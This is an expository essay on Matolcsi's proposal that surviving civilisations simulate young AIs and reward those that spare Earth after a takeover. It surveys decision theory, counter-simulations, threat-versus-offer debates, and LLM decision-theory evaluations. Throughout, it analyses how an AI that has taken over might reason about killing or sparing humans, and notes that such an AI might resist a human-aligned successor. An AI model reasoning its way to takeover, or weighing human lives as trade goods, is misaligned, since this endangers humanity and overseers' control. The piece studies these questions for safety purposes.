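Matolcsi would run many simulations anyway, because people don't maximise expected value and he isn't sure that an AI that has just taken over will either. If the AI ignored any possibility less likely than one in five, it would ignore a single simulation offering 100 planets, since the chance of being in it is only 10%. With 1,000 runs, it would instead ignore the possibility of being in base reality, and would spare Earth for a tenth of a planet. The extra runs would take few additional resources, because they would share the same total reward and Matolcsi expects the computing to need little compared with the planets. He also thinks it about 50% likely that the civilisation would need some kind of simulation to find out which AIs spare their humans.

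The number of simulations also matters to an AI that wants only its own survival. On Matolcsi's terms, its chance of surviving in a simulation is at most 25% if it refuses and 50% if it spares Earth, however many simulations there are. With one simulation and p at 0.1, the AI is probably in base reality, where it survives either way, so its overall chance is about 92.5% if it refuses and 95% if it complies. With 1,000 simulations, those figures fall to about 26% and 50%.

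### Binding itself while it is still unsure

The simulations can influence an AI that follows causal decision theory only for a limited time. In the example with 1,000 runs, the AI starts with odds of 111 to 1 that it is in a simulation, and its expected gain from sparing Earth is 11 times its expected loss. Evidence of base reality reduces both the odds and this ratio in proportion. Once the AI has seen evidence more than 11 times as likely in base reality as in a simulation, which is only about 3.5 bits, it should keep the planet. Running more simulations wouldn't extend this period, because a million runs would raise the starting odds a thousandfold and cut the reward in each run by the same factor. Increasing the total reward would extend it.

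This is why Matolcsi wants the AI to change its code early. A causal AI that is still unsure whether it is in a simulation has an ordinary causal reason to do so, since the simulators inspect the code and reward the change. It can foresee that it may later regret the change, but it would lose a planet only in base reality, and it has already taken that loss into account.

A superintelligence might prefer to leave the humans alive for now and decide later. One commenter suggested that an AI could wait until it was able to run powerful simulations itself, then kill everyone if the trade turned out to be bad. Someone replied that most of the expected loss from sparing people comes before the AI is very smart, so an AI that waits has already taken most of that loss. It has also missed Matolcsi's deadline, so it forfeits its planets in every simulated run. An updateless AI could wait without changing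 its mind, but it would have to meet the same deadline to receive its planets.

Another commenter thought the AI would have to commit before gathering evidence about how intelligent humans are, since that evidence might convince it that humans could never have solved alignment. Someone replied that superintelligences trading across worlds can take as long as they like to work things out. Both commenters could be right about different AIs. An updateless AI can study humans for as long as it likes because it will still choose the policy that looked best beforehand, but a causal AI that studies them too closely may decide to abandon the deal.

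The AI might also never weigh the offer at all, which Matolcsi counts among the ways his plan could fail. It might see no reason to give up a real planet for the sake of simulators it has never met. He guesses that such an AI would struggle to carry out a complicated takeover, but he admits that some people are very shrewd about power and would never take a simulation argument seriously.

Even an AI that takes the deal may kill a great many people first. Matolcsi expects it to care much more about winning than about the planets it would forfeit for those deaths. The arithmetic supports this. Assuming one planet per star system, the reachable universe contains at least 10²¹ planets. With a reward of 100 planets and p at 0.1, an act of violence that raised the AI's chance of taking over by one part in 10¹⁸ would be worth more to it than the whole reward. If the reward were a ten-millionth of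 the universe, the act would still have to raise that chance by only about one part in 90 million. The bargain can protect people from an AI that has already won, but gives them almost no protection while the AI is still fighting for control.

### When the AI runs simulations too

One commenter wrote that "two can play this game". After it wins, an unaligned AI could run its own simulations of societies on the verge of building AI, and let the young AIs in them do as they please. The simulations could be short and crude, as long as they fooled a young AI. If humans run s simulations, the unaligned AI needs to run roughly s × p/p′ to lower a young AI's estimate of the probability that it is in a simulation run by humans to p′. For example, if p is 0.1 and humans run 1,000 simulations, the unaligned AI could lower that estimate from 99% to 1% by running about 11,000.

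The same commenter doubted that this arms race would ever happen, and it would achieve nothing for a paperclip maximiser. Sparing Earth in a simulation run by an AI means giving up only a simulated planet, which neither loses nor gains any real paperclips. The expected gain from the human simulations is still 11 times the expected loss in base reality, however many other simulations there are. The AI could try to change this by rewarding copies that refuse to spare Earth. Matolcsi replied that the AI would have to offer more than humanity, which would take far more resources than running the simulations. It would also gain nothing if the copies shared its goal, because it would have turned the same planets into paperclips itself.

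An AI that follows causal decision theory also can't affect whether Earth is spared by running counter-simulations, because by the time it can run them, it has already made that decision. It would run them only if it were updateless or had bound itself to do so. But an updateless AI with a linear goal isn't influenced by the number of simulations.

An AI that wants to survive may also value the survival of its copies. Matolcsi suggests it might conquer the universe, run many simulations of its own youth, and let every copy live for ever. He says he doesn't know how to reason about this, and that it might make the AI unwilling to hand power to a successor that shares human goals. It wouldn't necessarily make the AI kill anyone. With 1,000 human simulations and 11,000 of its own, such an AI would have about a 99.25% chance of surviving if it refused the deal and 99.5% if it spared Earth. The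 AI's own simulations reduce the benefit of sparing Earth from about 25 percentage points to a quarter of a point, but that is still enough if the AI loses practically nothing by giving up a planet.

The commenter's larger claim was that humans can't get a better deal than ordinary bargaining would give them, however many simulations they run. If Alice would win a fight over a pie with probability 1 − p, Bob can expect to negotiate a share of about p, and creating copies of Alice won't get him more. Humanity's share might be enough to keep it alive for a billion years or for only one. Greenblatt agreed with the principle but thought a hundred-millionth of the AI's expected resources should be enough to stop it from killing people, so even a small p could suffice.

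### Rival bidders

If humans in other worlds can make the AI an offer, so can other agents. Soares imagined an AI in another lost branch offering to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclip maximiser would turn one planet into staples. Another commenter asked why a paperclip maximiser that had won wouldn't simulate young AIs and reward those that rewrote themselves to want paperclips.

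Matolcsi answered that humans want something unusual. Some would give up a whole galaxy in the worlds they win to keep Earth in the worlds they lose, whereas an AI with a linear goal has no special attachment to one planet. A short calculation supports him. Let u be the weight of the worlds the staple maximiser controls, and v the weight of those the paperclip maximiser controls. If the staple maximiser offers two planets for one, it gains only if v is greater than 2u, and the paperclip maximiser gains only if 2u is greater than v. They can't both gain at this exchange rate or any other, so two AIs with linear goals and the same view of the odds have no reason to trade. Soares's example would work only if the staple maximiser cared less about its last two planets than about its first staples in someone else's world.

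Bidders with unusual goals might exist, but most would have no reason to want Earth in particular, so the AI could sell them other planets and still spare humanity. Their bids would matter if they raised the price of planets in general, because by sparing Earth the AI would then give up whatever another bidder would trade for a planet. In the example with 100 planets, the AI would keep sparing Earth until that price rose above about 11 planets.

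One commenter worried that the extinct relatives of crocodiles might once have had a 20% chance of giving rise to a civilisation that aligned its AI, while humans had perhaps one chance in 10,000. An AI thinking about this early enough might commit itself to whatever the largest coalition wanted, rather than what humans wanted. Matolcsi doubted that such a civilisation would care much about crocodiles, its less intelligent cousins, whereas some of humanity's descendants might be people who remembered being afraid that AI would kill their families. In any case, a request to be kind to crocodiles wouldn't stop the AI from sparing people too. Matolcsi concedes that an AI might imagine so many possible simulators, with such different wishes, that it gave up trying to please any of them, but he thinks this quite unlikely.

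Competition is a more serious problem if the AI follows causal decision theory and takes simulations very seriously. Greenblatt expected that anyone with enough computing power could persuade such an AI to give up everything it owned. Bidders would compete until they gave up about as much as the AI's resources were worth, so humans couldn't hope to get a huge share for little in return, though they could still trade with whoever ended up with the resources. Matolcsi thought that humanity's descendants might well be the first simulators the AI thought of, in which case humans would get their concession before the AI considered other bidders. If the AI had already rewritten its code to protect Earth, later concessions to other bidders need not affect the people living there.

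### An offer or a threat

Many decision theorists think a sensible agent should ignore threats, because nobody gains by threatening an agent that is known to ignore them. The bargain would therefore fail if it counted as a threat. A proposal is usually considered a threat if it leaves its target worse off than if the other party had never tried to influence it. By that test, the version without simulations is an offer, because a paperclip maximiser that refuses keeps its whole world, and the humans in the other world keep planets they would have kept anyway.

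Soares argued that the simulations could turn the deal into a threat for an AI that cares about its own experiences, weighted by how many copies have them. In the example with 1,000 runs, suppose the AI wants the typical copy of itself to do well. Every copy that takes over would get a universe without the simulations, but with them 99% of the copies get a tenth of a planet if they comply or a server if they don't. Whatever the AI chooses, it is worse off because the civilisation ran the simulations, and Soares thinks a sane AI of this kind would ignore them. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, or as many contented copies of itself, loses nothing from the simulations.

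Matolcsi tried to avoid this problem with a rule that every simulated AI should end up glad to have existed. The rule is partly meant to keep the proposal from counting as a threat, so even an AI that refuses gets a server. His terms for AIs that want only to survive fit the rule less well, since the civilisation would create copies and then switch off at least three-quarters of those that harmed their humans. Whether a copy gains from a life with a 25% chance of continuing depends on what it wants. Nelson's 2007 scheme is even closer to a threat, because it relied on stopping a copy just before it finished the one computation it cared about.

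A commenter who thought the plan amounted to fooling young AIs warned that older superintelligences might retaliate. Matolcsi replied that he wasn't trying to make any AI act against its own interests. He conceded that AIs that want only to survive might get a better deal from someone else, but said he was still offering them something good in return for little. The simplest version of the bargain, in which a paperclip maximiser gives up one planet and gets more than one back on average, avoids most of these difficulties.

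### Keeping a promise that nobody can enforce

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another page on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that humans should not let an AI grow into a superintelligence in return for a share of the universe, because nobody could then punish it for breaking its word. It also argues that humans should not count on the AI to have a sense of honour. On the page's account, people evolved a general distaste for cheating because natural selection could not easily produce genes for keeping promises only when a reputation was at stake, and there is no reason to expect training to give an AI the same distaste. Even human honour often fails when one side becomes much stronger, as when European colonists broke their treaties with Native Americans.

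According to the page, a weaker AI might sincerely promise to behave, particularly if its makers had trained it to talk like an honourable person. But the superintelligence it becomes may feel no more bound by that promise than an adult feels by one made at age four. Humans also can't tell a sincere promise from a lie or a mistake. The page compares them to someone buying a used car for $8,000 that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. A buyer who can't check the car needs to be more than 80% sure that it works. If the salesmen can see which buyers can't check, they will sell those buyers the broken cars.

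Matolcsi's bargain requires the AI to change its code, so it doesn't depend on the AI keeping its word. The simulators' advisers check the change in a simulated history. Nobody checks in base reality, but the AI has to decide before it knows whether it is in a simulation. If it only pretends to bind itself, it fails the inspection in the simulations and loses the reward there, so pretending is no better than refusing openly. Both are worse than complying whenever the inequality holds.

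The page's point about honest mistakes is harder to answer. Suppose a young AI sincerely tries to bind its successors, but three times in ten it fails and a later version breaks the deal. The AI still has the same reason to try, because it loses three-tenths of its expected reward but also gets the planet back in three-tenths of the worlds where it had given it up, so the ratio of what it gains to what it gives up stays the same. But the people in those worlds die, and a larger reward would prevent this only by persuading the AI to take more care. Matolcsi expects any sensible AI to solve this problem anyway before it builds smarter successors.

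A promise can also hold between agents that can read each other's minds. The page describes programs, written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that play the prisoner's dilemma after examining each other's source code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Any two FairBots cooperate, even if written in different programming languages. Nobody needs to punish a FairBot for defecting, because another FairBot would have found no proof that it would cooperate and would have defected too.

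The paper concludes that two superintelligences could make deals in this way, but that humans can't read an AI well enough to join in. The civilisation that would reward the AI could read it well enough, because it has superintelligences of its own. The weak point is then the AI's knowledge of the civilisation, which it has to infer because it can't examine the civilisation directly.

### How present-day models reason about such choices

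Nobody can test how a superintelligence would respond, but researchers have tested language models on related problems. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and told each one how similar its opponent was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six of the models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, and they switched to full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in seven of ten trials, and never cooperated above that level. GPT-4o chose more or less at random.

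The models that cooperated seem to have done so mainly for selfish reasons. Kundu and colleagues had another model classify the reasoning, and it found that the models consistently cited their own payoff, rarely mentioned the total for both players, and argued as Hofstadter does more often when the similarity was high. This is roughly how a logical or evidential AI would have to reason to accept the bargain. The models were much less cooperative in games with more than two players, which is a bad sign for pooled deals between many types of AI. The models may also not weigh the evidence very carefully, since Gemini and Claude models responded even to similarity scores that were random noise.

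Other researchers have asked models directly about Newcomb's problem and similar problems. In 2024, Oesterheld and co-authors published a set of such questions, some testing whether a model understands the decision theories and others asking what it would choose. They found that more capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory over causal decision theory. Kundu and colleagues quote Anthropic as reporting the same trend in its 2026 evaluation of its model Claude Opus 4.7.

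We can't tell from either theory whether a model is updateless, and updatelessness matters most once an AI is sure that it has won. Emery Cooper, one of Oesterheld's co-authors, looked at 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with the evidential answer. Only two separated updateless theories from an evidential theory that updates. On 13, she thought that evidential decision theory, its updateless version and functional decision theory (a member of the logical family) all gave the same answer, so the model departed from all three. These disagreements are therefore very weak evidence about whether it would pay in a counterfactual mugging. A commenter on *Opus 4.7 Part 1 The Model Card* thought people exaggerate the difference between functional decision theory and an updateless version of the evidential theory, and knew of no case where the two clearly differ. For this bargain,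 it probably doesn't matter which of those two an AI follows.

Some recent models favour functional decision theory, which would support the bargain. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred it in 100 answers out of 100. But the paper's main experiment suggests that such preferences can shift. After reinforcement learning in prisoner's dilemmas against a twin, the model Kimi K2.6 became 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct, based on 1,000 answers. Further training could move an AI towards or away from the bargain before it took over. A model may also endorse functional decision theory because it was trained on many forum posts supporting it, and still choose differently when it could lose control of a planet.

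The AI might instead want only a high score from whatever process is grading it. *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*, a forum post from February 2026, discusses such AIs. Matolcsi's proposal suggests one reason they might respond to distant incentives. An AI in training already has to predict which actions its graders will reward, and he thinks guessing what the simulators want is a similar problem, though harder because the AI has never met them. After a takeover, it could set its own score as high as it liked, so it would lose little by leaving Earth alone and would have good reason to avoid being switched off. But an AI that responds to distant graders will respond to any of them it believes in, so humans who wanted it to spare Earth would first have to convince it that they, or people like them, would be the ones grading it.

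## What the AI must believe about the humans who would pay

An AI that has taken over cannot meet the people who would reward it. It doesn't know which civilisations like ours kept control of their AI, how rich they became or what they came to care about, so it too has to reason about a class of possible partners. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi concedes that no AI should expect him personally to run the simulation, but he thinks it can infer that whoever does will have similar motives. This requires only that some people in a civilisation that kept control of its AI were unsure beforehand whether it would.

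An average over the class is enough for an AI with a linear goal. Let r now stand for the chance that humans who win go through with the offer, and let a and b describe how the reward depends on the AI's choice when they do. The condition for sparing Earth becomes

p × r × B(a − b) > (1 − p)c.

If p is 0.1, the loss is one planet and dependence is perfect, the fund must exceed 9 planets when the winners are certain to hand it over, 18 when r is 0.5, and 90 when r is 0.1. The AI is indifferent between every winning civilisation giving 18 planets and one in ten giving 180.

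Matolcsi also wants the AI to estimate p for a wide class of civilisations roughly like ours. Soares instead estimates the odds from today's position, and suspects that very few nearby quantum branches contain survivors. To raise the AI's estimate, Matolcsi would simulate some societies even less coordinated than ours. An AI that had beaten an incompetent humanity would then suspect that more competent ones existed and were running the simulation. He would also simulate Earths in much smaller universes, so that an AI in a universe like ours might hope for payment from a bigger one.

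### What a promise made today is worth

Matolcsi wrote his post partly for AIs to read. He said that if he lived to see a good future, he would put a lot of his resources into the simulations and payments. In the first comment, Buck advised him to commit only to thinking the argument through once superintelligence had arrived, because acausal trade could be dangerous. Matolcsi later agreed, citing the risk of blackmail.

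In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Wei Dai doubted that anyone could make such a commitment, because he saw nothing people could do today that would bind what they become after the transition. So nobody knows whether the winners will pay, and he thought this weakened the argument considerably.

Matolcsi explained that he wanted to commit because he expected to stop being afraid. At present he fears that AI will kill everyone he knows, and a sliver of the universe seems a small price for preventing it. A million years after a success, he and his friends would be safe, and ten planets might look like a lot to pay for one planet in somebody else's world. He described the promise as his current self yelling at his future self to pay anyway. A promise merely to think carefully would not do, because a future self with nothing at stake might think carefully and decide that he was a total utilitarian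 after all. (A total utilitarian wants as much wellbeing as possible, and would keep the ten planets.)

Wei Dai asked why the future self would listen. He imagined a child who yells at his future self that if he ever has lots of money, he must spend it all on comic books and action figures. The adult ignores this. Ben Pace had known some adults to make such commitments to themselves, but he wouldn't believe most people who said they would follow through. Matolcsi thought the child would usually keep his word if he solemnly promised only a hundred-millionth of his future fortune, which is $10 for a billionaire.

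Wei Dai was not persuaded. The adult might pay because he was unsure whether he owed something to his former self, and Wei Dai expected people in the far future to have resolved that uncertainty. The $10 is also trivial to a billionaire because he has run out of better things to buy. A utilitarian who values every planet equally would always have a use for more, so losing a hundred-millionth of 10²¹ planets, or ten trillion planets, would not be trivial to him.

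This is a good reason to expect that a civilisation of utilitarians would refuse. But Matolcsi needs only some people with their own resources to honour the bargain, not the whole civilisation. If everyone's values converged so fully that no faction dissented, or if nobody could act on dissenting values, he would not call the result a glorious future. The AI's estimate of r therefore depends on whether it expects the winners to keep disagreeing and to own resources separately.

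By the end of the thread, Matolcsi had weakened his pledge. He promised that if humanity wins and he is alive to see it, he will remember how frightening it was not to know. He will then argue for the scheme, and spend a significant part of his own resources on it if necessary, provided nobody has found a new reason against it and it uses only a small fraction of the universe. He asked others to leave similar promises, or at least to mark their agreement.

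### Whether even odds are enough

One commenter thought none of this mattered much, because a young AI won't know whether the winners will keep their promise, so it will put the chance at 0.5 and still take the deal. The arithmetic is right, since a 0.5 chance only doubles how much the winners must promise.

But an estimate that comes purely from ignorance gives the winners no reason to hand over planets. If the AI would have estimated 0.5 whatever they were going to do, they lose nothing by keeping their planets. The AI is then like Soares's rock, which cooperates whatever the other player does. An AI that could follow this reasoning would lower its estimate. For an AI too young to predict the winners, Greenblatt suggested a binding promise from humanity, but Wei Dai says nobody can make one.

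The problem is smaller if some winners would pay without expecting their payment to have influenced anything. They might keep their word out of habit, or pay out of sympathy for the people in the lost worlds. An AI could estimate how common such people are from what humans have written and done, without simulating anyone. Greenblatt agreed with Soares that kindness was more likely than trade to keep humans alive. He still guessed that, if kindness had not already largely ensured human survival, trade had a 35% chance of mattering, or 20% on Soares's more pessimistic view of the risk.

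But kind winners might rescue people themselves instead of giving planets to AIs. One commenter proposed that the winners simulate many possible worlds, find the people about to die, and bring them into the winners' own world. Soares thought this might avoid some of the overhead of a trade. An AI that expected such rescues would have no reason to spare anyone, because nobody would be offering it anything in return.

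Greenblatt thought a promise made in advance was important only under fairly narrow assumptions. People who care about other universes as much as their own can compensate the AI when the time comes without having promised to. Those who follow causal decision theory have no interest in influencing distant aliens, and updateless people behave as if they had already promised. That leaves people who follow evidential decision theory and care less about other universes than their own. He did see some use in clarifying humanity's likely policy so that AIs could predict it more easily.

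### The child and the fireman

Matolcsi thought that if the winners do pay, people alive today would be partly responsible, because a decision here to pay if we win is evidence that others like us, including those who do win, will decide the same way.

Soares compared this to a child who watches a fireman pull a woman out of a burning building and says he would do the same if he were that big and strong. Their reasoning may be slightly alike, but the child deserves hardly any of the credit. When a commenter asked whether he meant that the child was partly responsible, Soares said he had intended something closer to a reductio ad absurdum. He added that the comparison would fit better if the fireman were saving the child.

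Matolcsi agreed that people here can claim no more credit than the child if the payers come from dath ilan, Yudkowsky's fictional and far more competent version of Earth. But if the payers are genetic copies of people now alive and faced the same danger with the same doubts, their decisions to pay should correlate fairly strongly with ours.

Greenblatt worked out a similar idea as insurance. In the example, the inhabitants of three planets each face an independent 50% chance of losing control to an AI, and would give up to a thousandth of their future resources to avoid dying. If they agree that any planet that keeps control will pay the AIs on the losing planets to spare the people there, people die only if all three planets lose. Each planet's chance of survival rises from 50% to 87.5%, but a planet that would not have paid if it had won is not covered.

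Soares objected that competent civilisations could work out their own odds before joining, and would refuse to pool risk with less competent ones, just as healthy people would refuse to share an insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who has a throat tumour. Greenblatt answered that people would want to join at the age of ten, before anyone had started smoking. By that reasoning, an updateless civilisation would still pay after learning that its odds were good. Matolcsi admitted that the most competent civilisations lose their incentive to pay once they learn their position, though they might still pay out of charity. He later said he would emphasise insurance more if he were rewriting the post.

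Greenblatt thought the pool could work even if few civilisations kept control. Even in the worst tenth of scenarios, he expected more than one in a thousand of the civilisations that looked about as competent as ours to keep it. At exactly one in a thousand, each winner would have to pay about a thousand times what each losing AI gives up. If each AI gives up a hundred-millionth of its universe, each winner pays about one part in 100,000 of what it owns.

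Soares replied that the failures might be almost perfectly correlated. Alignment could be a problem that dath ilan can solve but every Earth-like civilisation is nowhere near solving, in which case no one in a pool of Earths would be left to pay the AI. This also weakens Matolcsi's answer to the fireman comparison. An AI can infer more about the payers' decision from ours if they closely resemble us, but they are then also more likely to have failed at alignment.

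A forum post from May 2025 is titled *If one surviving civilization can rescue others, shouldn't civilizations randomize?* A small example shows why they might. Suppose there are two approaches to alignment, only one of which works, and every civilisation gives the first a 60% chance of working. If they all choose it, there is a 40% chance that they all fail and nobody is left to pay. If each tosses a coin instead, about half succeed whichever approach works, and they can pay for the rest. Each civilisation lowers its own chance of success from 60% to 50%, but its people survive either way if the bargain holds. The civilisations would all have to be willing to pay, even though they choose different approaches to alignment.

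### What a year's delay costs

For many AIs, the main loss from sparing people would be time. According to Matolcsi, Toby Ord calculated that an AI loses three galaxies for each year of delay. If a galaxy has 100 billion stars with one planet each, that is 300 billion planets a year, or nearly 10,000 a second. An AI that starts one second late because people are living where it wanted to build therefore loses thousands of times more than it would by giving up Earth itself.

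Matolcsi's lower figure, one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe, is equal to three galaxies. His higher figure, one part in a hundred million, assumes that the nearest expanding aliens are at least 100 million light years away, because he argues that they would have reached Earth already if they were more common. The higher figure is rough. If the two sides expand at nearly the speed of light and meet halfway, a year's delay moves the AI's frontier inwards by half a light year out of 50 million. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the AI loses about three parts in a hundred million rather than one.

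Matolcsi imagines the universe divided equally among the people now alive, so that 80 of them would own a hundred-millionth of it. The table extends his calculation to include the chance of winning and the chance of paying. It shows roughly how many people would have to pledge their entire share, assuming 8 billion owners, a p of 0.1 and winners who judge the AI's conduct perfectly.

| Loss from a year's delay | If all keep the pledge | If half do | If one in ten does |
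|---|---|---|---|
| One part in 5 billion | 15 | 29 | 145 |
| One part in 100 million | 720 | 1,440 | 7,200 |
| Three parts in 100 million | 2,160 | 4,320 | 21,600 |

Few people would give away everything. If each pledged a thousandth of their share, a thousand times as many people would be needed, and the middle figure would be 1.44 million, still a tiny minority of humanity.

The delay might be much shorter than a year. Matolcsi suggests that if an AI took time to make sure of its successors' goals before launching probes, it could build its industry on Mars in the meantime. The commenter habryka was more concerned about the danger to the AI. While it holds back for the sake of the people on Earth, someone might build a rival, or an asteroid might hit. If sparing people added even a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything, the AI's expected loss would be a millionth of the universe,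 a hundred times Matolcsi's higher figure for delay. Matolcsi didn't see why the AI would need to hunt down everyone in Argentina to secure its position.

Greenblatt estimated the necessary payment at between a billionth and a ten-millionth of the winners' resources. He expected it to be much higher if the payers wanted to change how the AI takes over, or if competition between AIs made delay extremely damaging. An AI that prefers having things sooner would also require a larger payment to wait.

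### What the bargain multiplies

Habryka accepted that arguments of this type work, but described the trade as a potential multiplier on humanity's success at alignment that doesn't change the ranking of worlds. Only the worlds where humans keep control have anything to trade with, so anyone who wants to save people in the other worlds should still try to keep control in as many worlds as possible. He could not see how the argument would change what people ought to do now. The trade also doesn't give humans a larger share of reality overall, since humans who keep control give up more planets than those who lose it get to keep.

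Another commenter replied that a lot of people might still not be killed, in the most straightforward sense, and that common-sense morality should therefore worry somewhat less about AI takeover. Habryka thought one could win any argument with this kind of reasoning. He could promise to simulate many early Earths on which AI progress was slow, and then tell people to expect slow progress. The commenter's narrower claim was that even if there is only one base reality and people care only about what happens there, the bargain can save lives in it, because it can change what an AI there does.

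The two of them were counting different things. If p is 0.1 and the winners give up a ten-millionth of what they own, humanity's expected share of the universe falls very slightly below a tenth, but the proportion of worlds with living people could rise from 10% to nearly 100%. At p = 0.5, that proportion could only double. The possible gain in lives is therefore greatest when success is rare, as long as the winners still have enough to offer. If humans never succeed, they have nothing to offer, although one commenter thought more competent aliens might give up resources on their behalf.

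Habryka thought the harm of a takeover should be measured by the loss of humanity's entire future rather than by lives lost. He believed most people would see that loss as far worse than a few billion deaths, which would undo a few decades of population growth. Matolcsi respected that view but wanted its holders to be open about it. He objected to people who warn parents that AI will kill their children and then say they wouldn't give a hundred-millionth of their resources to prevent it.

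He also thought his argument was a strong reason to doubt that the probability of an AI killing literally everyone was above 80%. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from September 2025, likewise says that a takeover by misaligned AIs would probably kill a large fraction of people but is unlikely to cause literal extinction. The notes, which are described in the text as speculative and low-effort, agree with habryka about the practical consequences. They say that someone who expects 25% of people to die in a takeover should probably act much like someone who expects 90% to die. They leave out the possibility that we are living in a simulation, which they call "a huge complication".
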